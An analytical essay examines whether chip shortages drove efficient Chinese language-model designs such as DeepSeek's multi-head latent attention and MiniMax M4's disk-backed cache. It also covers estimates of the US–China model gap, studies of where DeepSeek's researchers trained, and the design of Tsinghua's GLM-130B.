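MiniMax's M4, released on 3 December 2026, uses sparse attention in all 68 attention layers. The model has 2.74 trillion parameters, 66 billion of them active. MiniMax says all heads share one set of keys and values, and each layer reads only selected blocks of the text. The cache per token is a quarter of the previous version's size, and the model generates text eight times as fast. According to Chi and Xu, founder Yan Junjie said only about 0.2% of the data enters the calculation.

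More unusually, M4 moves most of the cache out of the accelerators' fast memory and onto solid-state drives, the kind of storage found in laptops. Fast memory holds only an index and the blocks the model uses most. Drives are far too slow to supply data at the moment a layer needs it, so M4 predicts which blocks a later layer will need, and the drives can deliver them while the chip is still working on an earlier layer. DeepSeek also keeps part of V4's cache on disk, but it does so to avoid processing the same document again when several requests share it.

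MiniMax explains the change by saying that high-bandwidth memory capacity was a primary constraint on its research, because texts were getting longer and China has relatively little of this memory. The design eases that shortage, and prediction in advance is part of the model's structure, not just its software. A company with enough fast memory would have had less reason to build this design. But fast memory is expensive everywhere, so an American company that wanted to process long texts cheaply could also find the method useful.

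Yan's public statements also support both explanations. At a company event on 6 December, Yan gave M4 50 points out of 100 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint in building it. But Yan also said that extreme efficiency was a precondition for continuing to advance the frontier, and not only a way to save money, according to 凤凰网's *闫俊杰复盘MiniMax一年* (2026). MiniMax used 30 to 40% of its research computing for reinforcement learning and evaluation, which consist largely of generating text. A model that needs less computing to generate text can go through more reinforcement learning on the same chips, however many chips its developer has.

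MiniMax reports that M4 on Huawei's Ascend 950DT has three times the throughput of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300, at 100 tokens per second for each user. The 950DT has half the GB300's memory capacity and 13% of its arithmetic speed. If the figure is right, design and software can make up for much weaker hardware. But the model, the chip and the software all differ between the two systems, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the new attention method. Shan and colleagues found that software changes alone raised V4's throughput on an accelerator from the US company AMD more than 100-fold within a month of release, as engineers replaced slow routines and got a shorter number format to work.

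### What the savings cost

Some of these savings make models worse at certain tasks. Hugging Face reports that V4-Pro's score on a test of finding particular passages in a long text stays above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens but falls to 0.59 at a million. Compression may be partly responsible, since an entry that averages 128 tokens can't preserve every name and number. But models with other attention methods can also get worse as texts get longer. In DeepSeek's comparison on this test, V4-Pro did better than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro but worse than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

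The training schedule also suggests that sparse attention needs care. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash with full attention for the first trillion tokens and introduced sparse attention only once the training texts had reached a length of 64,000 tokens. It trained V4-Pro with full attention for even longer.

Zan and colleagues at Meituan tested how much further they could cut the indexer's work. When one layer reused another's selection, quality dropped substantially. They fixed this by training the indexer to choose tokens useful to both layers, and the model then did as well as one with full attention. Quality held up only when no more than two layers shared a selection. Another method first picks out promising pages of text and then scores only the tokens on them. It slightly reduced quality but needed no extra training.

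StepFun's engineers believe that restricting each token to experts on at most four servers makes DeepSeek-V3 less expressive, but they note that nobody has studied the effect well.

The clearest loss in performance comes from using fewer parameters. V4-Flash has 284 billion and V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. With both at maximum reasoning effort, Flash scored 91.6% on a programming test, close to Pro's 93.5%, but on a test of short factual questions Flash scored 34.1%, compared with Pro's 57.9%. Longer reasoning can make up for a model's smaller size on many problems, but it can't supply facts the model never stored.

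## Whether scarcity caused the efficient designs

Chinese developers have published many of the best-known ways to save computing power and memory, and US export controls have limited the chips they can buy. Many commentators conclude that the shortage led to the designs. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), for instance, presents DeepSeek's use of H800s as an adjustment to the controls. But a company can buy a different chip without designing a different model. The conclusion that a shortage caused the designs rests on four premises:

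1. Chinese laboratories had fewer or worse chips than they would otherwise have bought.
2. Their designs save what those chips lacked.
3. They adopted the designs for that reason.
4. Laboratories without the shortage did not adopt them.

The last of these is stricter than the argument requires. A US company might adopt a design to cut its prices while a Chinese company adopts the same one because it can't buy chips. The argument depends on whether the Chinese company would also have adopted it just to cut prices, and other companies' behaviour is the best evidence we have about that.

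### Thompson and Amodei on DeepSeek-V3

Two commentators disagreed in January 2025 about whether scarcity explained DeepSeek-V3's design. Ben Thompson, an American technology analyst, wrote that all of DeepSeek's design decisions "only make sense if you are constrained to the H800" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He thought that with H100s, DeepSeek would probably have used a larger cluster and far fewer optimisations for low bandwidth.

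Thompson is probably right about how DeepSeek divided training among its chips, since the H800's slow links gave the company a reason to avoid tensor parallelism. But his "all" is too strong, because the slow links do not explain multi-head latent attention (MLA), the mixture of experts or the limit on how many servers each token can reach. These would have been just as useful on a larger cluster of H100s.

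Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that V3's low cost needed no special explanation. According to Data Center Dynamics, Amodei put the historical fall in the cost of a given level of performance at about four times a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before Amodei wrote, so by then a model as good as Sonnet should have become three to four times cheaper to train. V3 was also weaker than Sonnet, which Amodei counted as another factor of two:

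expected saving = 4^(months ÷ 12) × 2

A twelve-month gap implies an eightfold difference in training cost. Eight times DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million is about $45 million, which is consistent with Amodei's disclosure, noted by Willison, that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train.

A slower trend would also fit. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, the same formula gives a 5.7-fold saving and a cost of $32 million for Sonnet. Amodei's figure for Sonnet is too vague to distinguish between the two rates, and it is unclear whether it leaves out earlier experiments, as DeepSeek's does.

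Amodei's calculation is a good reply to anyone who thinks V3's unusually low cost must have an unusual cause. It is a weaker reply to Thompson, because a trend is made up of separate inventions, and people had reasons for making each one. Amodei conceded that it was new for a Chinese company to be the first to demonstrate the expected savings, which a chip shortage might explain. He also has a stake in the question, because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and still calls for tighter controls on Chinese laboratories' access to computing power.

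### Why a shortage might lead to inventions

John Hicks proposed in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when an input becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it, an idea economists call induced innovation. Later economists objected that a company gains from any saving, whichever input it comes from. Daron Acemoglu's work on directed technical change added an opposing effect, in which inventions for use with a plentiful input can be more profitable because they have a larger market.

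The chip controls have a close historical parallel in the American Civil War, which cut off most of the American cotton supply to British mills. W. Walker Hanlon's *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (2015) shows that when the mills turned to Indian cotton, which was harder to prepare for spinning, British inventors patented many more machines for preparing it. The equivalent of making that substitute more usable would be writing better software for Huawei's chips, which Chinese companies have done, and not necessarily designing models that need fewer chips.

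A chip shortage, unlike a small budget, makes efficiency worth more to a company than its computing bill suggests, though not necessarily more than it is worth to a giant competitor. Suppose a new design cuts computing needs by 20% and costs $10 million to engineer. At market prices, a company that spends $50 million a year on computing breaks even in the first year, while one that spends $5 billion saves $1 billion and so has far more reason to do the work. Now suppose the smaller company can't buy any more chips and would gladly pay three times the market price. The computing it frees up is then worth $30 million to it instead of $10 million.

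There is little direct evidence on the chip controls. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a study of thirty semiconductor companies found no sign that the controls had hindered innovation. The affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents. These companies make chips, though, not language models. Government subsidies or the prospect of taking over Nvidia's customers could also explain the higher research spending, and patent counts don't show whether an invention saves computing power.

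### How short of chips the laboratories were

Chinese companies ordered more than a million H20s in early 2025, which shows that they wanted more chips when they could buy them. The most specific figures for DeepSeek come from the leaked minutes of its founder Liang Wenfeng's 2026 meeting with investors. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, reports that the company had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months, so it may have had far fewer while it was building V4. Huawei had allocated it 16,000 Ascend 950s, fewer than the larger internet companies received, according to ChinaTalk.

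Neither DeepSeek nor Liang had confirmed the minutes when Zhang wrote. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round days after the remarks went viral. The suspension makes it more likely that the leak was genuine, but doesn't confirm any particular number in it.

Brookings blames the shortage on limited capital as well as export controls. It compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. Liang said in 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem. But by 2026, according to the minutes, he was telling investors that the largest AI models had about 800 billion active parameters and that DeepSeek could not afford to train one, even if it spent all of its new funding, more than $7 billion, on computing.

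That seems too pessimistic for pretraining alone. Training such a model on 35 trillion tokens, about as many as Meituan used for LongCat-2.0, would take 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations. At 40% of peak speed, this is about 118 million H100-hours, or $240 million at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3. Liang may have been including experiments, reinforcement learning and the chips needed to serve the model. But pretraining would take 20,000 chips eight months, and DeepSeek could use them for little else in that time. Chips therefore seem to limit pretraining more than money does.

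Other Chinese companies may be less short of chips than one would expect from the export rules. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) cites a Chinese report from June that large technology companies were increasingly buying Nvidia's export-controlled B300 chips directly instead of through intermediaries. Outside data on China's computing power is also incomplete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that its database covered only 10 to 20% of a market researcher's estimate of the country's total.

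Monthly records of the chips each laboratory owned or rented would show how many it had. To know whether it was short of chips, we would also need records of the orders that sellers or governments refused, because a laboratory might have had few chips only because its budget was small.

### Whether the designs save what was short

A company with too few chips is short of everything a chip provides, so nearly any saving helps it. The designs match that general shortage, but they match the limits of particular chips much less closely. The H20 is short of arithmetic but has plenty of memory. When serving few users, it has 25% less delay between tokens than the H100, according to ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20*. A laboratory designing for the H20 should therefore have saved arithmetic and used memory freely, whereas MLA uses extra arithmetic to save memory. StepFun's Step-3 suits the H20 far better,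 as its engineers said when they released it.

The H800 is the more promising case for scarcity as a cause. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) calls DeepSeek an example of "countering restrictions with innovation", and says its improvements to pipeline and data parallelism made up for the chip's limited bandwidth. These improvements changed how the training was divided up, not the design of the model.

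Someone with both H800s and H100s could settle this by training small versions of V3 on each chip, with the same network between servers, and removing one feature at a time. A feature that compensates for the H800's slower links should save noticeably more time on the H800. If MLA saved the same amount of time on both, as its purpose suggests, the slow links would not be the reason for it. The experiment would cost little compared with training a frontier model, but nobody appears to have published one.

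### The developers' reasons

Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, made the most direct case that scarcity drives efficient design at a Beijing conference in January 2026. He said that being poor makes it necessary to develop algorithms and computing systems together, and that "if you're very rich, there's little incentive to do that," as translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

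Liang reportedly made a similar argument to investors, saying that US companies "don't develop the capability" because they do not have to cut costs, in the unofficial translation published by The Low Down (2026). But Liang was trying to raise money and had good reason to present efficiency as a lasting advantage that richer competitors would not copy.

Liang's 2024 interview, from before V3, is harder to fit into this account. Asked why DeepSeek had not copied the structure of Meta's Llama, as most Chinese companies did, Liang mentioned limited resources. But Liang also estimated that Llama's structure was two generations behind the international frontier in training efficiency and running costs, according to ChinaTalk. Liang estimated that China's best laboratories needed twice as much computation as the world's best because of weaker model structures and training methods, and twice as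 much again because they used data less efficiently, making four times as much in total. DeepSeek was trying to close that gap.

If Liang was right, the leading foreign laboratories already had more efficient designs in 2024 than anyone in China, even though they had more chips. DeepSeek would then have been catching up in efficiency as well as coping with a chip shortage. Liang could only have been guessing about closed models, but his remark is evidence that DeepSeek thought it was catching up.

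DeepSeek's efficient designs may also stem from the company's history. Gregory Allen told a congressional committee that some of its methods came from machine-learning research and intensive computing optimisation at High-Flyer, the hedge fund that set it up. Liang said in an interview translated as DarkWaves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) that many of High-Flyer's original team had worked on AI. People who have spent years making programs run faster will probably try to make a language model efficient too, whatever chips they have.

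Other Chinese developers explain their designs by what they want the models to do. At the Beijing conference Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, named two aims, learning more from each token of training data and handling long texts, and said that both lead to better agents. Yang said a training algorithm called Muon doubled how much Moonshot's model learned per token. Muon came from outside the laboratories that export controls left short of chips. Keller Jordan, who later joined OpenAI, introduced it in 2024 while competing to train a small copy of GPT-2 as fast as possible.

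Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, thinks Chinese researchers prefer problems already shown to be solvable. Once they know a method works, they improve it quickly with few chips. On this view, the efficient designs owe as much to research culture as to hardware.

Interest in fitting models to chips also predates the controls, but uncertainty about future models stopped the idea in 2021. According to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), Lin recalled that colleagues from Alibaba's chip team asked that year what kind of model people would be using in three years, the time it takes to produce a chip. Lin did not dare to commit to an answer and now regrets it.

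The best evidence of motive would be dated internal records showing who proposed MLA, what they said it was for, and which alternatives DeepSeek rejected. Without those records, the models DeepSeek builds now that it has more chips can provide some evidence. Scarcity becomes a more likely explanation for the earlier designs if the next models use a much larger share of their parameters for each token or compress the cache less. It becomes less likely if they continue in the same direction, although DeepSeek could also do that out of habit.

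### What developers with more chips built

Among models whose structure is public, it is hard to see the two national styles that analysts often describe. In *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence says that American laboratories use plentiful Nvidia chips to push performance as far as possible, while Chinese companies take a leaner approach that may give up some performance. The table uses developers' published specifications and leaves out shared experts, which process every token.

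| Model | Country | Experts per layer (used per token) | Active share of parameters | Attention method | Number format of released parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 256 (8) | 5.5% | MLA | FP8 |
| Kimi K2 | China | 384 (8) | 3.2% | MLA | FP8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | France | 128 (4) | 6.1% | MLA | FP8 or FP4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | US | 128 (1) | 4.3% | Heads share keys and values; three layers in four read only nearby text | BF16 or FP8 |
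| gpt-oss-120b | US | 128 (4) | 4.4% | Heads share keys and values; every other layer reads only the last 128 tokens | FP4 for the experts |
| Nemotron 3 Super | US | 512 (22) | 10% | Mostly running summaries, with a few standard layers | BF16, FP8 or FP4 |
| Solar Open 100B | South Korea | 128 (8) | 12% | Heads share keys and values | BF16 |

All seven models are mixtures of experts. Kimi K2 uses the smallest share of its parameters for each token, but Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b also use a smaller share than DeepSeek-V3. Nemotron 3 Super, which Nvidia pretrained in its own 4-bit format, used the shortest number format for most of its training. Nvidia isn't short of chips, but it has a commercial reason to use the format because it wants to sell chips with 4-bit circuits.

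Multi-head latent attention (MLA) is the only feature that seems specific to Chinese labs, and the French company Mistral has also adopted it. Mistral Large 3 has nearly the same structure as DeepSeek-V3, but with half as many experts, each twice as wide. Mistral trained it on 3,000 H200 GPUs, which no export rule prevented it from buying.

The American models save memory in other ways. In a long text, each new token adds 576 numbers to the cache in each of Kimi K2's 61 layers, or 35,136 in total. Llama 4 Maverick has 48 layers, but only 12 of them keep the whole text, at 2,048 numbers per token each, or 24,576 in total. gpt-oss-120b has 18 such layers at 1,024 numbers each, or 18,432. The comparison shows that companies with plenty of chips also put some effort into keeping the cache small. It doesn't show that their designs are better, because both models are smaller than Kimi K2 and at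 least half of each model's layers can't see distant text.

However, all the other models in the table came out after V3 and their developers could have learned from it, so earlier models are more informative. In early 2024 the best-known mixture-of-experts models from outside China were Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, xAI's Grok-1 and Databricks' DBRX, which each used 25% to 28% of their parameters per token. DeepSeek-V2, released that May, used 9%. DeepSeek was well ahead of other open-weight developers in using many small experts, and this is the best support in the design record for the claim that scarcity mattered.

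Google had gone just as far in 2021, though, with GLaM, a model it described in a paper but did not release. GLaM had 1.2 trillion parameters and used 8% of them for each token. In 2019, Noam Shazeer, then at Google, proposed that all of a layer's attention heads share one set of keys and values, because reading them from the cache was slowing down text generation. The US company Inflection said in November 2023 that it had trained Inflection-2 on 5,000 H100s in a mix of number formats that included FP8, a year before V3. Each of these savings therefore had a precedent at a company under no export controls. DeepSeek took them further, combined them in one model and published the details.

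Details of closed American models could strengthen or weaken the case that scarcity caused the efficient designs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish their best models' total parameters, active parameters or attention designs. Analysts reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts, but OpenAI did not confirm it. Liang's figure of 800 billion active parameters, if it is right, is 16 times the number in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But a model with that many active parameters could still be very sparse. If they were 5% of the total, the model would have 16 trillion parameters.

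Prices are only a rough guide to how efficient a model's design is. Amodei pointed out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than the original GPT-4 and cost customers a tenth as much, so some American designs, chips or software must have become much more efficient before DeepSeek-V3. An outsider can't tell which, and a price also includes a profit margin.

The US companies could largely settle the dispute by publishing the structures of the models they were running in 2023 and 2024. If GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were dense, or had a few large experts and large caches, then DeepSeek was doing something its unconstrained rivals were not. If they were already as sparse as V3, the case for scarcity would be very weak. The companies have since replaced these models, so the details would reveal little about their current ones.

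### Whether inventing efficient designs takes many chips

Even if a shortage of computing power pushes laboratories to be efficient, it should also make efficiency research harder, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. ChinaTalk argues that access to a lot of it was probably crucial for DeepSeek, which found its methods by trial and error. Allen told Congress there was some merit in the view that DeepSeek's gains show export controls are failing, but he rejected the idea that developers no longer need huge numbers of advanced chips.

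In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much computation went into developing each of 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. About half would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to eight H100s, or to the amount of computation used to train GPT-2. Among the innovations that needed a lot of computation, the amount doubled every year. The count gives every innovation equal weight, so the half that needed little computation may account for much less than half of the benefit.

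Small experiments can also understate how much an innovation helps at larger scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) started from an estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed innovations one by one from small models, they could account for less than a factor of 10. Much of the rest came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage over the earlier type of network grows with the amount of computation. A laboratory that could run only small tests might have tried the transformer and seen only a modest improvement.

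These findings are compatible with Liang's reported comment to investors that free exploration "needs very few" chips and mainly takes ideas. A researcher can come up with something like MLA on a handful of chips, but DeepSeek needed far more, which it had, to test whether it still works at the scale of V3.

### Experiments that Chinese laboratories did not run

At the Beijing conference, Lin described how scarcity holds back research. Lin said that US computing power might be 10 to 100 times China's and that a huge amount of it goes into research on the next generation of models, while at Alibaba "just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources" (Business Today, 2026). Lin also recalled that the Qwen team in its early days lacked the resources to run every pretraining experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, so it built a 1.8-billion-parameter model to test ideas. Tests at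 that scale can miss innovations whose benefits appear only in large models.

This difference in research computing was part of the reason Lin put the chance of the world's leading AI company being Chinese within three to five years at 20%, an estimate Lin called optimistic. Yao agreed that chips were a bottleneck, but said that Chinese laboratories also invest little in unproven areas such as long-term memory because people there prefer safer problems. More chips would not necessarily change that preference. The two explanations are hard to separate, since a researcher with little computing power has good reason to avoid experiments that will probably fail.

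According to the minutes, Liang blamed computing resources for all of the differences with the United States in talent, models and applications. But Liang also gave another cause for part of the gap. In the same meeting, Liang said the gap in post-training was mainly in high-quality labelled data, which was limited by time, not money or chips. About half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on labelling.

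### How far Chinese models trail

Published estimates of the gap between US and Chinese models range from almost nothing to a year and a half, mostly because they measure different things. Stanford HAI's 2026 report concluded that China had "nearly erased" the US lead, according to Rogelberg's *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (2026). The website *US vs China* gives the report's figure as 2.7 percentage points in March 2026. That figure comes from Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, after an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gives about 3% in October.

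These percentages don't form a single trend, and the gap did not triple between March and May. Arena measures which answers people like, and many of its users ask questions that both models can answer well. The fall from 9% to 6% in one month also shows how much such figures depend on one or two releases.

Estimates in months measure how long ago the best US model was as good as the best Chinese one is now. In January 2025 Amodei compared V3 with US models 7 to 10 months older, according to BGR. A Mozilla report puts Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In November 2026 Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, gave the US laboratories a lead of six to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a gap of up to nine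 months. Liang's reported estimate for DeepSeek is the longest, at 12 to 18 months.

A lag in months is easier to interpret than a percentage, but it depends on which tests are used and covers only the US models that outsiders can test. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu AI, said in January that the gap might be widening, because most American models are closed and Chinese successes with open models can give a false impression.

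The lag can be compared with what the difference in computing power would predict. If the cost of a given level of performance falls fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated, a country with one-*r*th of the computing power has to wait until the cost has fallen by a factor of *r*:

lag in months = 12 × ln(*r*) ÷ ln(4)

Wang says that the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China, which gives a lag of 17 months on Amodei's trend and 22 months on the slower trend that Ho and colleagues found. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek used about a twentieth of the computing power of the leading US companies, which gives a lag of 26 months on Amodei's trend. Wang and Liang themselves report much shorter lags, of six to nine months and 12 to 18 months respectively.

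This calculation is crude because national totals include chips that serve customers, and the computing power that laboratories put into their best models may differ much less than the totals do. Even so, Chinese laboratories seem to get more out of their chips than the general trend would predict. One possible reason is efficient designs. Another is that following a method others have shown to work takes fewer experiments. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that US federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models' answers, though analysts say this is not the only explanation.

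The designs are unlikely to give Chinese laboratories a lasting advantage, because the laboratories publish them and US companies can use them on more and better chips. If Chinese models stay this close behind US models for years, the cause is more likely to be something competitors can't get from published work.

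## Universities and the movement of researchers

Some of the knowledge needed to build a frontier model is never published. Researchers learn it at universities and in laboratories, and take it with them when they change jobs. Where they trained could affect a country's models in two ways. A university might teach particular methods, so that its graduates build recognisably different models. Or it might only add to the number of capable researchers, so that the country produces more good designs of the same general kind.

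### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traces the careers of the 223 people named on DeepSeek's first five research papers. In June 2026, Zegart and Johnston published an update through the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford University. It adds the papers on V3.2 and V4 and covers 356 authors.

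They looked up each name in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research papers, and collected every institution the person had listed on a publication. Arranged by date, these institutions approximate the person's career. In the update, they found such records for 271 authors. Of these, 145 (53.5%) had listed only Chinese institutions, and 80 had listed an American one at some point. Among authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. Thirty-one people worked on all seven papers, and ten of them had never listed an institution abroad.

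The 70.3% figure is weaker evidence about migration than it seems, because everyone in the sample contributed to a Chinese company's papers. Most of them were therefore bound to be in China, and Chinese researchers who settled in the United States had little chance of being included. It is more surprising that nearly 30% ended up outside China. Some may have left DeepSeek, but some of these records probably belong to other people.

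OpenAlex often mixes up authors with the same name, a particular problem for Chinese names written in Latin letters. In *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, Zhao and Chen (2025) checked its records for 900 Chinese scholars and found that 87 had more than one author ID and 72 had none. They also found that OpenAlex had probably merged three people named Zhang Zhiguo, since it listed three unrelated sets of institutions under that name.

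The 2025 study shows signs of such mix-ups. Its list of American institutions includes the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, a children's hospital and a fuel cell maker. Its median author had published 24 papers, although DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described the people behind V2 as mostly recent graduates and doctoral students. The study also records Liang as moving repeatedly between China and the United States, but ChinaTalk's translation of a 2024 interview describes Liang's background as entirely local, and Tech Buzz China's *LIANG Wenfeng* (2026) calls Liang the only major Chinese AI chief executive who never worked in a US laboratory.

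Both versions of the study count 31 people in the core group, meaning those who worked on every paper covered. Anyone on all seven papers in the 2026 version was also on the five in the 2025 version, so these are the same 31 people unless the update's stricter rule for including authors changed the group. The 2025 version had records for 28 of them and found that 14 had never worked outside China, while the 2026 version puts that number at ten. Four people could have taken posts abroad within a year, but it seems more likely that OpenAlex changed its records.

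Mixing up researchers who share a name tends to add foreign institutions to careers that had none, so the true share of wholly Chinese careers may be above 53.5%. But OpenAlex misses time abroad that led to no publication, such as a master's degree or an internship, so the share could also be lower. DeepSeek probably relied mainly on people trained in China, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

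The study also counts every author equally, which is a bigger problem when the question is about model design. V3's 197 authors included 30 people who labelled data and 17 who worked in business and compliance. A few engineers decide how a model's attention or experts will work, so the percentages could look the same wherever those engineers had studied.

### The researcher who proposed MLA

Liang did not name the young researcher who first thought of multi-head latent attention (MLA), but said that nobody on the V2 team had returned from overseas and that "they are all local".

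This seems to contradict the Hoover data, in which half of the core group had foreign affiliations. The two accounts could both be roughly right if Liang meant only that DeepSeek had hired nobody from a job abroad. In the 2025 study, 31 of the 49 authors with an American affiliation had it for just one year, as a visiting student might.

A researcher trained mainly in China may have proposed an attention method that Mistral, in Paris, later adopted. The idea also depended on foreign research, since much of the earlier work on attention that the researcher had reviewed came from American companies such as Google.

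The researcher's employer may have mattered as much as their university. According to Liang, anyone at DeepSeek could use the training cluster without approval, and managers assigned more people and chips to an idea once it looked promising. KrASIA's *Fresh faces, bold results* attributes MLA to this way of working. A classmate who joined one of the many Chinese companies then copying the structure of Meta's Llama would have had less opportunity to try such an idea.

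### Most Chinese researchers in the United States stayed

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion to the Hoover study. They took a random sample of 175 papers from NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of the 675 authors, 100 had earned their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

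The two studies are compatible because they start from different groups. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers work in the United States, and 100 of them return to Chinese laboratories that employ 300 researchers who never left China. Then 90% of the researchers in the United States stayed, but a quarter of those in the Chinese laboratories have American experience, and all of that quarter returned. Sheehan and Zhuang measured something like the 90%, while Zegart and Johnston studied only researchers at one Chinese laboratory.

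The groups also differ in age and length of stay. The researchers Sheehan and Zhuang studied already had a paper at a top conference in 2019, and 40 of those who stayed are now professors. Many of DeepSeek's authors were still students in 2019, and most of those who went to the United States stayed only briefly.

The 87% comes from a sample of 100, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 92%. Sheehan and Zhuang also assign institutions to countries by headquarters, so a researcher who moved from Seattle to Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would count as having stayed in the United States.

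A country can keep most of the foreign researchers who come to it and still attract fewer new ones. Among authors at NeurIPS, the share who had studied in China as undergraduates rose from 29% in 2019 to nearly half in 2022. The share working at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28% over the same period, while the share at American institutions fell from 59% to 42%. Sheehan and Zhuang infer that more Chinese researchers are now choosing to stay in China, which would also explain why DeepSeek could hire so many researchers who had never left.

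These researcher counts could explain why China now produces more strong models than it did in 2019, but we have to trace particular people and designs to see whether researchers' training affects model design.

### GLM-130B, a model sized for one server

GLM-130B, which researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing trained in 2022, is a well-documented case of tight budgets affecting a model's design. According to *GLM-130B*, a history by the university's Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG), the group decided in December 2021 to build an open model in Chinese and English on the scale of OpenAI's GPT-3, but no organisation was willing to pay for it. The group began with a small loan of GPUs, then tested its software on whatever machines it could get, including Huawei's Ascend 910, Hygon's chips and the Chinese Sunway system. In late April 2022, the start-up Zhipu AI lent it 96 servers, each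 with eight Nvidia A100s, for about 60 days.

The group chose the model's size so that other people could run it on one such server. Each server had eight A100s with 40 GB of memory each, or 320 GB in total. At two bytes per parameter, a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, would take 350 GB, which is too much to fit. A model with 130 billion parameters takes 260 GB. The remaining 60 GB is enough for the KV caches of about eight texts of the maximum length, 2,048 tokens.

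Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GLM-130B*, explain how this limit determined the number of layers. They took the model's width, 12,288, from GPT-3. A layer of that width has roughly

12 × 12,288² = 1.8 billion parameters

so 130 billion parameters allow about 70 layers. The exact number came from the parallel layout. The team divided the model into eight pipeline stages of nine layers, then removed one layer from each end to make room for the parameters that convert tokens to vectors and back, leaving 70. Meta, which had far more GPUs, later did the same with Llama 3, so this detail has nothing to do with a small budget.

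Cheap hardware also influenced GLM-130B's number format, FP16. FP16 and BF16 both take 16 bits per number, but FP16 covers a much narrower range, so large values can overflow and make training collapse. BLOOM, a model of similar size from an international research collaboration, avoided this by using BF16. Zeng and colleagues rejected BF16 because it took about 15% more memory in their tests and, more importantly, because older GPUs such as Nvidia's V100 do not support it. To stabilize training with FP16, they settled on an unusual way of rescaling the vectors between layers after more than 30 failed trials, and they cut the adjustments to the token vectors to a tenth of their normal size.

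The computing resources of its future users mainly determined GLM-130B's size. The Tsinghua group had 768 GPUs for training, which took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, less than 1% of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model. Meta's later formula would have suggested using that much compute to train a model of about 42 billion parameters on 1.3 trillion tokens. The group wanted to match GPT-3, so it built a much larger model, which it could train on only 400 billion tokens. It estimated that a model of this size needed about 4 trillion, so the limit on training compute mainly resulted in too little training text.

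Comparison with other models supports the group's explanation of the size. BLOOM and Meta's OPT both copied GPT-3's size and needed a server with twice as much memory to run at 16 bits. Some of BLOOM's developers were also academics, so a university background did not by itself lead to the smaller size. Well-funded companies can make similar choices, as OpenAI did three years later when it fitted gpt-oss-120b into one 80 GB GPU for much the same reason.

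### What Tsinghua's spin-offs kept

Zhipu grew out of the same Tsinghua group, and their work on GLM-130B is hard to separate. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, led the project. Three of the main student authors did part of the work as Zhipu interns, and the company's staff helped test the model. *From GLM-130B to ChatGLM* (Dong, 2023) shows how the research led to Zhipu's early chat models within a year or so. Tsinghua is still a joint author of the GLM-5 report.

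The university's most distinctive design idea has disappeared. GLM was originally the name of a training method in which the software removes passages from a text and the model fills them in using the words on both sides. GPT-3 and most other models use only the preceding words. Zeng and colleagues thought that using context from both directions was a major reason their model did well. GLM-5 keeps the name, but it generates text from left to right as competing models do, and it uses DeepSeek's attention method.

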